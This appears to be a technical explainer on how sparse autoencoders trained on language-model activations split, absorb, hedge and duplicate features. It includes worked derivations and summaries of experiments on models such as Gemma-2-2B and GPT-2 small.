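Adding the second latent to the probe made the score jump for the letter L but left it roughly level for N. Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.03 after looking at such curves, in which splits produced jumps of 0.05 to 0.1.

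In an idealised case, the latents that split a letter never fire on a wrong token and never overlap. A latent that covers a share s of the letter's tokens then has a precision of 1 and a recall of s, so its F1 is 2s/(1 + s). If two latents divide the tokens equally, F1 rises from 0.67 to 1 when the second is added. A rise of only 0.1, from 0.9 to 1, would mean that one latent already covered about 82 per cent of the tokens, so the test can detect quite uneven splits.

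The test works less well when a factor is split into many small pieces. With m equal pieces, k of them give an F1 of 2k/(k + m). If m is 64, the second piece raises the score from 0.031 to 0.061, a gain just under the threshold, and each later piece adds less. The test would report no split even though 64 latents shared the factor. For the same reason, a latent specific to one word, like the "short" latent in absorption, would usually add too little to count.

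The test also misses duplication, because a second exact copy of a latent adds no information and leaves F1 unchanged. A jump in F1 is not enough to identify the kind of split, since two meaningless halves of a factor would raise F1 as much as the upper- and lower-case latents do. The added latent may not be a piece of the factor at all, since a probe can give it a negative weight to cancel the other latent's false positives.

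Finally, someone has to think of the factor and label it beforehand. Few people would have thought to label base64 strings by whether they decode to ASCII.

### Width and sparsity in later work

Chanin and colleagues applied the test to Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They found more splits per letter in SAEs with a lower L0, where fewer latents are active at once.

Transcoders, close relatives of SAEs, predict a layer's output from its input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. When they increased the dictionary from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number in use grew almost in proportion. The additional latents could have represented rare features, but Bushnaq and colleagues compared the latents' directions and concluded that the transcoders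 were splitting features.

Their own method breaks the model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 parts whether they allowed it half or four times as many as in their main experiment. The model must keep working when any combination of the parts that the method marks as unnecessary for an input is switched back on. Narrow pieces of one mechanism would fail this test, because switching several of them on together would make the layer's output too large.

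The strength of the sparsity penalty also affects splitting, but a stronger penalty does not always increase it. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used a small network with 64 hidden neurons and tasks simple enough to limit the number of meaningful features. With an L1 coefficient of at least 0.1, the number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. At 0.01 it kept rising up to the largest dictionary, which was sixteen times as wide as the layer. A weak penalty thus led to more splitting here, whereas Chanin and colleagues found more splitting in sparser SAEs. However, they counted the pieces of a single letter rather than all the features in a dictionary. An L1 penalty also does not guarantee a limit. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that, with unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can have one direction for every data point.

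Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) challenge the idea that wider dictionaries simply divide features more finely in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two large embedding models. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they compared firing patterns instead, the figures were 60 per cent for one model and 66 per cent for the other. The larger SAEs kept a similar number of broad latents and added many narrow ones.

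Peng and colleagues also found general latents that disappeared and then returned as SAEs grew. In a 512-latent SAE, one latent for text beginning with "a" fired on at least 88 per cent of the examples for each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, its counterpart still fired on every "ah" example but on only 24 to 39 per cent of the others, which had separate latents. In much larger SAEs, a general "a" latent reappeared. By the definitions used here, the disappearance was partly absorption, because the "ab" latent's direction included some of the direction for "a".

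Width was probably not the main cause of this pattern. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per input in the smaller SAEs and 128 in the largest. When they raised the smaller SAEs' limit to 128, the dip disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents, which fits what Chanin and colleagues found for first letters.

O'Neill and colleagues' results complicate that explanation. In their smallest astronomy SAE with 16 active latents, more than 1,100 of the 3,072 directions had close matches (cosine similarity above 0.95) at both larger widths. The number fell sharply when they allowed more active latents. A direction can change without splitting, though, and their threshold was much stricter than 0.7. Both groups also studied embeddings of whole texts, so the 70 per cent figure may not hold for activations inside a model that generates text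 one token at a time.

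## Why a sparsity penalty rewards splitting

An SAE's training loss can favour splitting even when the network has no finer features to find. Suppose a network has two features, A and B, with perpendicular directions of length one. When both are present at strength 1, the activation vector is the sum of the two directions. A dictionary with one latent for each feature reconstructs this vector with two activations of 1, so the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. A dictionary with a third latent, pointing along the sum, can reconstruct it with that latent alone. The sum has length √2, so the penalty is then proportional to only about 1.41.

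| Features present | Total activation with latents for A and B | Total activation with a third latent for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (one latent) | 1 (one latent) |
| B | 1 (one latent) | 1 (one latent) |
| A and B | 2 (two latents) | 1.41 (one latent) |

Every decoder direction has length one, so the total activation is the length of a path from the offset c to the reconstruction, with one straight leg for each active latent. The path is shortest when a single latent points directly from c to the target. For nine perpendicular features, each of strength 1, replacing nine separate latents with one such latent would reduce the total from 9 to 3.

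An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce the pattern in the last column. The latent for A computes the strength of A minus the strength of B, so it gives 1 for A alone and 0 for the pair. The latent for B does the reverse. The pair latent adds the two strengths, subtracts 1 and multiplies the result by √2, so it fires only when both features are present. Each feature is split because one latent fires when it occurs alone and another fires when it occurs with the other feature.

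*C²R* extends the argument to TopK SAEs, where replacing two active latents with one lets another latent be active. This helps only if reconstructing something else requires that other latent, so the incentive should be strongest when the limit on active latents is tight. That fits the result of Peng and colleagues, whose general latents stopped disappearing when they allowed more active latents per input.

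### Common combinations and rare features

A latent for a combination takes a place in the dictionary that another feature could have used. If an SAE already has latents for A and B and can add one more, it could add one for the pair or one for a third feature C, which is perpendicular to both and also has strength 1. With the usual L1 loss and λ = 0.2, the pair latent lowers the loss by about 0.11 each time A and B occur together. A latent for C lowers it by 0.81 each time C occurs, because the SAE otherwise can't reconstruct C at all. The pair latent therefore lowers the total loss more if the pair occurs more than about 7.6 times as often as C. At λ = 0.5, this threshold falls to about 2.4 times. An SAE can therefore miss a rare feature while representing a common combination of two features it already has.

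A wider dictionary has room for C, but also for more combinations of features. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, credits earlier work with the argument that an SAE with enough latents should represent combinations of features rather than individual features. If the dictionary has a latent for A in every context where A occurs, a latent for A alone is unnecessary.

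This could also explain why Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "the" in different kinds of mathematical prose. The network might have one feature for "the", one for abstract algebra and one for topology, but none for "the" in either subject. An SAE could still learn a latent for "the" in each subject. If the three features were perpendicular and equally strong, the two latents' directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because they share the "the" component. The SAE would then have clusters of latents with similar directions even though the network's own features had no such clusters.

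A latent for "the" in abstract algebra should make "quotient" more likely whether it represents a feature of its own or adds the general algebra direction to the direction for "the". The effects of these latents on the next word therefore don't show which of the two is happening, and a split can be a refinement and still result from the loss.

Features also vary in strength, which creates more combinations to represent. If A has strength 2 and B has strength 1, separate latents for A and B have a total activation of 3. Combining the latent for equal parts of A and B with the latent for A lowers the total to 2.41. Adding a latent that points directly at this mixture would lower it further, to 2.24.

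Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version of this result. They consider inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in a space of d dimensions. The dictionary has d perpendicular latents, which would be enough to reconstruct every input exactly if there were no penalty. The argument has three steps:

1. The L1 penalty shrinks every active latent's contribution by λ. (Their loss halves the squared error, so the shrinkage is λ rather than λ/2.)
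2. When all d latents are active, an error of λ remains along each of their directions. Along the diagonal between them, the error is λ√d.
3. Activating a new latent slightly lowers the loss whenever the error along its direction exceeds λ. The diagonal meets this condition whenever d is at least 2.

Dalili and Mahdavi show that the same is true of every other direction except the existing directions and their opposites, as long as λ is smaller than t/√d. They also show that if a dictionary is padded with exact copies of its latents, rotating a copy by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss. Exact duplicates are therefore unstable in this setting and can move apart to cover different mixtures. The proofs assume the best possible activations for each input and apply only to L1.

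### A thousand latents for two clusters

Makelov, Lange and Nanda's toy model rules out another possible explanation for excess latents, that an SAE has overfitted a limited sample. They generated points in 100 dimensions from two equally common clusters, whose centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 2. Every point is one of the centres plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension. The clusters overlap so little that more than 95 per cent of points can be assigned to the right one.

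An SAE with two latents, each pointing at one centre, might seem ideal here. Makelov and colleagues assumed this form and searched for the encoder scale and threshold that gave the lowest loss at each strength λ of the L1 penalty. The SAEs they trained with only two latents reliably converged to roughly this solution for λ between 1 and 3.

They compared it with a dictionary of 1,000 untrained latents. They drew its encoder directions at random from the same distribution as the data, scaled them, and used the same directions at length one for the decoder. All the latents had the same threshold, and they tuned only the scale for each λ. The random dictionary had a lower total loss than the best two-latent solution for every λ up to about 7. Above that value, the two latents fired on fewer than 2 per cent of the points.

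Overfitting cannot explain this result, because Makelov and colleagues chose the random directions independently of any training sample. They estimated the expected loss over the whole distribution, so the advantage would remain with unlimited data. When they trained SAEs with many latents on these points, the SAEs also ended up with many active latents.

A point's average squared length is 104, with 4 from the centre and 100 from the noise. The two latents lie on a single line through both centres, so they cannot reconstruct the noise in the other 99 dimensions, and their average squared error is at least 99. Along that line, they already reconstruct the data as well as any dictionary could under the same penalty. The random dictionary must therefore gain its advantage by reconstructing some of the noise.

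The toy model is therefore better evidence that an SAE will use spare latents than that it will abandon a good latent for each cluster. The comparison doesn't include a wide dictionary that keeps the two ideal latents and uses the other 998 for noise. It also relies on a lot of variation that no small set of directions can describe. If a network's activations contain similar variation, an SAE could produce pieces with no clear meaning, like those for name position in GPT-2 small. But Makelov and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish that this happened in GPT-2. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether the position latents have different causal roles in the network, and found no study showing that they do.

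### Which latents can coexist

Dorrell's theory covers all dictionaries that minimise the loss, rather than comparing particular ones. The loss is the average over the data of

‖x − x̂‖² + 2λ‖f‖₁, where x̂ = Df + c

As in an ordinary SAE, activations cannot be negative and decoder directions have length one. However, each input's activations are the values that minimise the loss, as a perfect encoder would produce, rather than the output of an actual encoder. The penalty is 2λ instead of λ so that shrinkage is exactly λ.

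If a dictionary is at a minimum, no small change to its activations can lower the loss. From this requirement Dorrell derives a condition on each latent i:

1. Take all the inputs on which latent i is off.
2. On each of these inputs, divide the activation of every latent by its own average over the whole dataset, then subtract 1. This turns each input into a point with one coordinate per latent.
3. Form the convex hull of the points, which is the set of all their weighted averages.
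4. List the cosine similarities between latent i's direction and every latent's direction, and reverse their signs. The resulting point must lie inside the hull.

The condition is easier to understand for two latents. If latents i and j are sometimes off together, it requires that

(highest activation of j while i is off) ≥ (1 − cos θ) × (average activation of j)

where cos θ is the cosine similarity of their directions. Latent j must therefore fire strongly enough on at least one input where i is silent. This is usually easy for sparse features that occur independently. If j has strength 1 on 1 per cent of inputs, its average activation is 0.01. When the directions are perpendicular, j needs to reach only 0.01 on some input where i is off.

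A parent and child fail the test, as when i is a latent for "dog" and j is a latent for "labrador". Since every labrador is a dog, the labrador latent never fires while the dog latent is off, so the left-hand side is zero. The right-hand side is positive unless cos θ is 1, which would make the directions identical. No dictionary at a minimum of the loss can therefore contain both latents in this form, even if the network represents both features.

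The instability comes from the rule that activations cannot be negative. On pictures of labradors, the SAE can lower the dog latent's activation slightly and tilt the labrador direction towards "dog" to compensate, which reduces the total activation. If the labrador latent also fired on an input without a dog, the tilted direction would add some "dog" there, and the dog latent would need a negative activation to cancel it. One such input can therefore be enough to make the pair stable.

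The parent latent is also impure when the dictionary leaves out the child. If there is a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the dog latent's direction has to include some of the labrador direction, however different the two are in the network. The broad latents of a narrow SAE may therefore point towards an average of the more specific features they cover.

Mutually exclusive categories are much easier to represent. Suppose that each input contains at most one category, that some inputs contain none, and that category k occurs with probability qₖ. Giving every category its own latent satisfies Dorrell's condition exactly when, for each k,

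Σ qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all the other categories j. If the directions are perpendicular, the sum is just the probability that another category is present, which is always below 1. In the worst case, all the other directions are opposite to k and every term doubles. The condition still holds if the other categories together occur on no more than half of the inputs.

Splitting turns a hierarchy into exclusive categories. The SAE can have one latent for each breed, so that only one fires on any dog, instead of a "dog" latent and a "labrador" latent that both fire on labradors. Absorption also leaves one active latent per dog, but it keeps a general latent that fires only on dogs no specific latent covers. The absence of a general latent, as with base64 in Bricken and colleagues' 4,096-latent dictionary, is therefore poor evidence that the network lacks the general feature.

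### Where splitting stops

Dorrell's condition permits separate latents for two independent features, although a latent for their combination would lower the loss. The two results are compatible because the condition concerns small changes to latents already in use. A latent that never fires needs a different test, which Dorrell derives from the reconstruction errors. At a minimum, a new latent cannot help if every input satisfies

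‖x − x̂‖ ≤ λ

If a dictionary at a local minimum passes this test, no dictionary of any width has a lower loss.

An input with one active latent can pass the test, because shrinkage leaves an error of λ along that latent's direction. If two perpendicular latents are active, each leaves an error of λ, so the total error is 1.41λ and the input fails. The error is also above λ for any other two active latents with different directions. So with an L1 penalty, adding latents keeps helping until no input needs more than one direction.

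The resulting dictionary is organised by rays, which are half-lines that start at the offset c. Inputs on the same ray can share a latent, and inputs within λ of c need none. The narrowest dictionary with the lowest possible loss has one latent for each ray that contains an input farther than λ from c.

The loss also determines c. When λ is very small, each input's activation is nearly its distance from c, so the best c is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. When λ is larger, inputs within a distance λ of c contribute their squared distance to the total instead of their distance.

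Simple data may need few rays. Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross. The offset settled at the centre and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. Data on a single line need at most two latents, which is why a variable that is active most of the time can split into two latents with opposite directions. A language model's activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two inputs would seldom lie on exactly the same ray. Splitting could then continue until every data point had its own direction.

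This conflicts with Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features. Under an L1 penalty, such a dictionary could reconstruct each training input with its own single latent, which would reveal nothing about what different inputs have in common.

SAEs in use are far from this limit. Dalili and Mahdavi note that training often requires billions of activations, whereas even Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 had only 16 million latents. At realistic widths, a latent used for a combination is still unavailable for a feature that the dictionary lacks. Most directions in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-latent SAEs were still present in wider SAEs, but those SAEs capped the number of active latents directly, whereas Dorrell's limit applies to the L1 penalty.

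### A test on GPT-2 small

Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an existing L1 SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on activations from block 8 of GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The test used about 65,000 tokens from the same collection and the roughly 3,700 latents that fired on more than 0.5 per cent of them. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 per cent of tokens raised the number of pairs to 77 million, and still none violated it.

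Dorrell then applied the same SAE to activations from other layers, where there was no reason to expect it to be at a minimum. Dorrell found 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, none at layers 7 and 9, and 3 at layer 10. All were strict hierarchies, in which one latent fired only when another did.

Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violations, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. One latent that responded to foreign words in English text fired so widely on French Wikipedia that it was active every time a latent for "as" or "like" fired. In ordinary web pages, one latent fired on stray spaces, another fired on islands and beaches, and the two never fired together. In Python code, the second fired only on some of the indentation spaces that activated the first, so the two unrelated latents looked like parent and child. A hierarchy between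 latents may therefore come from using an SAE on unfamiliar data.

The absence of violations among 14 million pairs on OpenWebText is weaker evidence than it may seem. A single token on which the child fires without its parent can be enough for a pair to pass, so a child that fires with its parent 99 per cent of the time could easily pass. The result is therefore compatible with loose families of general and specific latents like those O'Neill and colleagues found. The violations on other data at least show that a pair can fail the test.

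Testing latents in pairs can also miss conflicts that involve several at once. To look for these, Dorrell tested each of the 25 latents closest to failing against groups of up to 100 others. None failed on OpenWebText, and 2 failed on code. The search was not exhaustive, and even a complete one could not prove that the dictionary was at a minimum, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

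A more basic limitation of Dorrell's theory is that it has no encoder. A standard SAE calculates each activation in one step, from a weighted sum of its inputs. When decoder directions overlap, the best value for one activation generally depends on the others, and a single step cannot always account for this. The one-step activations match the best ones when all the directions are perpendicular, but that is impossible in a dictionary with more latents than dimensions. A trained SAE may therefore split features for reasons the theory leaves out, or fail to reach a split the theory predicts.

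## Absorption: a general unit with gaps

Chanin and colleagues use the term "absorption" when a general SAE latent seems to track a feature that people can name but fails to fire on some examples of it. A more specific latent fires on those examples instead, and the exceptions look arbitrary.

A latent can also miss a case for reasons other than absorption, such as a threshold that is too high for a weak feature. The reconstruction then lacks the feature's direction, whereas in absorption another latent supplies it.

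Ordinary splitting is easier to notice than absorption. When "starts with L" splits into upper- and lower-case latents, each latent's description fits the tokens it fires on, and neither looks like a latent for the whole letter. In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to fire on some tokens that have the feature. Its decoder direction can be exactly right, and every token it fires on may have the feature, so reading those tokens doesn't reveal the gaps.

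### Moving the parent's direction into the child

Dorrell's condition rules out separate latents for a parent and its child at a minimum of the loss. Chanin and colleagues give a more direct proof that absorption lowers the loss. Suppose that the parent is present on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent, and that the child occurs only with the parent. The parent then occurs alone on 20 per cent of inputs. Both features have strength 1, and their directions p and c are perpendicular and of length one. The SAE has one latent for each, and a share δ of the parent's direction, between 0 and 1, moves into the child's latent:

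| | The encoder computes | The decoder adds |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent | strength of parent − δ × strength of child | p |
| Child latent | strength of child | c + δp |

When the parent occurs alone, the activations are 1 and 0, and the output is p. When both features occur, the activations are 1 − δ and 1, and the output is

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

The reconstruction is exact for every δ. The total activation on these inputs is 2 − δ, so the average over all inputs is

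0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.30 − 0.05δ

It falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 at δ = 1, where the parent latent is silent whenever the child is present.

This calculation overstates the saving, because the child's decoder direction now has length √(1 + δ²). If the SAE fixes that length at one, the child latent needs an activation of √(1 + δ²) to add the same vector. The average total activation becomes

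0.20 + 0.05 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²))

which falls from 0.30 to about 0.27. The saving is smaller, but it isn't an artefact of scaling, since the square root always grows more slowly than δ. Some SAEs leave the lengths free and multiply each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. Dorrell shows in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that this version has the same optimal solutions up to scaling, so it keeps the incentive to absorb.

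On inputs with both features, full absorption lowers the total activation from 2 to 1.41. A latent for a pair of independent features lowers it by the same amount, but it has to be a third latent, because each feature sometimes occurs without the other. Here the child never occurs without the parent, so the child's own latent can represent the pair, and absorption adds no latents to the dictionary.

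Once an SAE has absorbed a feature, further training may not easily undo the absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies create absorbed solutions that are partial minima, meaning that changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. In its example, one latent fires only for Border Collies and a second fires for the other three dog breeds.

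### A toy model with and without a hierarchy

Chanin and colleagues tested the argument on artificial data with four features, each with strength 1 and a direction perpendicular to the others in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 occurred on 25 per cent of inputs and the other three on 5 per cent each. They used 100 million inputs to train an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each.

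They then changed the data so that feature 1 occurred only with feature 0, still on 5 per cent of inputs. The latent for feature 0 kept the right decoder direction, but its encoder now subtracted feature 1, so it stopped firing when both features were present. It missed a fifth of the inputs containing feature 0 and never fired when feature 0 was absent. The decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of both features. Features 2 and 3 still had clean latents. Only the co-occurrence had changed, so the hierarchy must have caused the absorption.

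In two variations, the parent latent's activation fell, but not always to zero. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. The table gives the activations of the two latents.

| Variation | Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
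| Child occurs alone 5% of the time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

The derivation reproduces these numbers closely. In the first variation, δ is about 0.78, so the child latent's activation should be √(1 + 0.78²), or 1.27, and the parent latent should supply the parent's strength minus 0.78. The child latent's direction is fixed, so it cannot adjust the two strengths separately, and the parent latent fires weakly as a correction.

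In the second variation, δ is about 0.33. When the child occurs alone, its latent wrongly adds about 0.3 of the parent's direction. A single input in which the child occurs alone can satisfy Dorrell's condition, but here such inputs reduced the absorption without eliminating it.

Absorption doesn't depend on an L1 penalty either. Chanin and colleagues also trained a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs. Their data had 12 features, with about 2.1 present in an average input, and they set the limit to 2. The SAE absorbed the parent into the child, which freed an active latent to reconstruct something else.

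Larger toy models don't always behave this way. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs with an L1 penalty on 256 features in 64 dimensions. In some settings every feature belonged to a parent–child pair. No SAE recovered all the features. Full absorption would have produced a latent close to a mixture of two features, and no SAE had one. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference, nor did switching to the usual small-batch training.

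Hierarchy cannot explain that failure, because the SAEs also failed when there were no pairs. Without pairs, the typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its best-matching latent, and latents fired about 15 times as often as the true features. About eight features were present at once, far more than in the four-feature model. Plascencia's results show that training can miss a lower-loss solution, but not that SAEs with recognisable latents avoid absorption. The derivation therefore needs evidence from SAEs trained on language models.

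### The latent that misses "short"

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, trained on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for "starts with S" and has an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that start with S but not on "short". The model can spell "short", and a linear probe on the same activations classifies it correctly, so the activations must contain the information.

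Latent 1085 fires on "short" and variants such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

Chanin and colleagues ran two ablations to test whether the model uses this contribution. An ablation removes part of a network's activity to see how the output changes. The prompts listed words with their first letters and ended by asking for the first letter of "short". The researchers measured the model's score for S as the next token minus the average score for the other 25 letters.

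1. They set one latent at a time to zero. Removing latent 1085 lowered the difference by more than 6, whereas the effect of every other latent was well below 0.5.
2. They removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test. Ablating the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect.

Together, the two results show that the model was relying on the "starts with S" component of latent 1085. The first result alone could mean that the model needs to know which word it is spelling. The second rules this out as the main explanation, because the rest of the latent still identifies the word.

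Latent 6510 may make other errors for other reasons, so its F1 score is not itself a measure of absorption.

### Measuring the absorption rate

To count such cases automatically, Chanin and colleagues used the following procedure for each letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter with the k-sparse probing test for splits.
2. Collect the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
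3. Estimate the effect of ablating each latent on these tokens, using a gradient-based approximation.
4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 larger than the runner-up's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens that start with the letter and are correctly classified by the probe. The first step counts the latents from an ordinary split as main latents, so it isn't absorption when the upper-case L latent doesn't fire on lower-case words.

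Chanin and colleagues set the thresholds by inspecting examples, and judged that any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 over the runner-up would work about as well. The cosine threshold is mainly a quick filter that takes little compute. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's activations, about one random direction in nine would pass it, although most of the absorbing latents they found had similarities of 0.05 to 0.15. The procedure relies mostly on the ablation threshold, but doesn't repeat the second test on "short". It can therefore count a latent as absorbing when the latent's effect comes from something other than its spelling component.

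"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every language-model SAE tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B and L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in SAEs with 65,000 latents than in those with 16,000, and higher when fewer latents were active. The rate varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports absorption rates for SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with an average of 40 active latents. The rate was 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE and 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE, which must also reconstruct inputs from smaller subsets of its latents.

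Allowing more active latents lowers absorption but tends to reduce precision. In Gemma Scope, first-letter latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in SAEs with a high L0 had the reverse. No SAE matched the linear probe's F1.

The original metric probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where the parent latent fires weakly or where several latents share the absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has by then copied the letter to the position where it answers. Ablating latents at the word itself then has little effect, even if absorption continues.

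Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, adapted the metric to cover every layer, partial absorption and several absorbing latents. Such versions replace the ablation with a calculation. For a latent with activation f and decoder direction d, on an activation vector x and a probe direction q, the latent's share of the probe's signal is

f(d · q) / (x · q)

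where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries. Dalili and Mahdavi count full absorption when the main latents are silent and the largest other contributor supplies at least 40 per cent of the signal. This is quicker and works at any layer, but it shows only that a latent adds the direction, not that the model uses it.

Most of the evidence also comes from one spelling task, identifying a word's first letter. The task is convenient because every word has a known answer, but first letters may not be typical of what a language model represents. Dalili and Mahdavi extended the test to families of concepts. Less is known about how much the scores vary for reasons unrelated to absorption, because an audit of SAEBench, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), left absorption out on the grounds that it diagnoses one failure rather than general quality.

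### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Absorption gets worse in wider dictionaries, but narrow dictionaries have an opposite problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call hedging in *Feature Hedging*. If a dictionary has room for only one of two correlated features, the latent for that feature mixes in some of the missing one.

The parent and child from the derivation show why. Suppose the SAE has only one latent, with the same unit-length direction for its encoder and decoder, and no penalty. If the latent points exactly along the parent, it misses the child's direction on 5 per cent of inputs, and the average squared error is 0.050. Tilting it towards the child reduces the error on those inputs but slightly increases it on the 20 per cent where the parent occurs alone. The average error is lowest, at 0.038, when the child component is about 0.24 times the parent component. Chanin,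 Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained a single-latent SAE on data with these frequencies and found a ratio of about a quarter.

A stronger L1 penalty didn't prevent hedging between a parent and child. The child never occurs without the parent, so tilting the latent toward the child never makes it fire on additional inputs. When the two features were only positively correlated, a strong enough penalty did prevent hedging. When they tended to occur apart, the latent included a negative amount of the feature without its own latent, and a stronger penalty again made no difference. Adding a second latent solved the problem for correlated features, but for a parent and child it replaces hedging with absorption.

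| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | Parent and child each have one | Only one of the features has one |
| Main cause | Sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Parent latent's encoder | Subtracts the child | Adds some of the child |
| Parent latent's decoder | Clean | Includes some of the child |
| Relationship needed | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Gets worse when the dictionary is | Wider | Narrower |

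To measure hedging in language-model SAEs, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose components that the new latents represent. They measured how much the old latents' decoder directions differed between the two SAEs along the new latents' directions, and subtracted the result for random directions. They compared decoders because absorption leaves the parent's decoder direction unchanged.

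In tests of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, hedging was much stronger at widths of 4,096 and below, but every SAE showed some. When a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192, it came to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

Widening the dictionary until hedging disappears is probably impractical. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial features, deliberately uses SAEs with fewer latents than there are features, on the assumption that this is always the case for SAEs trained on language models. An SAE can therefore show hedging for the features it lacks and absorption among the features it has.

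### When a whole family merges

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which child features such as apple, banana and pear merge into a shared "fruit" direction and lose their own latents. The general latent then covers the whole family, whereas in the "short" case the specific latent survives and the general one has gaps.

They calculate when merging is cheaper. Each child's direction is v + αr, where v is the family direction, r is a direction specific to that child, and α sets how distinctive the children are. All these directions are perpendicular and of length one. If k children are present, an SAE has two options:

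- With a latent for each child, the error is zero and k latents are active. At a price of λ per active latent, the cost is λk.
- With only the family latent, one latent is active, but the SAE loses every child's specific part. The cost is α²k + λ.

The second option is cheaper when λ is above

λc = α²k / (k − 1)

With three children present and α = 0.5, the boundary is at λ = 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.90 with separate latents and 1.05 with the family latent. At λ = 0.5, the losses are 1.50 and 1.25, so merging gives the lower loss. With only one child present, merging never lowers the loss, because it doesn't reduce the number of active latents.

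The formula compares only two options. A latent for the exact combination of children would have no error and a penalty of only λ, which beats both. The boundary is therefore relevant only when the dictionary is too narrow to have latents for combinations. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it doesn't predict when a general latent will have gaps.

Simulations of 30 combinations of family size and α calculated the loss for each option directly, without training an SAE. The switch came within 15 per cent of the predicted λ in all 30. Trained TopK SAEs switched within one step of the predicted limit on active latents in 12 of 16 settings.

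Results for Pythia-160m, a small language model, are mixed. Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test that required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between the predicted boundary and the degree of merging. They found +0.41 and traced the failure to a bias from family size. They then developed another measure, based on how closely the SAE's decoder directions matched the family direction compared with the children's directions. On families they hadn't used to develop it, the correlations were −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11.

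They argue that hedging cannot explain these results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they checked had a median cosine similarity of 0.94. But according to Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, hedging changes the encoder and decoder in the same way, so a hedged latent would also have a high similarity. This check therefore doesn't rule hedging out.

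## Duplication: when two units count as the same feature

To decide whether two latents carry the same information on the same cases, we can compare the directions they add, when they fire, or how they affect the model's output. A pair that is identical in one respect can be completely different in another.

### Three similarities

Suvorikova and colleagues define a measure for each kind of likeness. Latent j has activation fⱼ and a decoder direction dⱼ of length one.

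- Decoder similarity is the cosine similarity of dⱼ and dₖ.
- Activation similarity is E[fⱼfₖ] / √(E[fⱼ²] E[fₖ²]), where E is the average over many inputs. It is 0 if the latents never fire together and 1 if their activations are always proportional.
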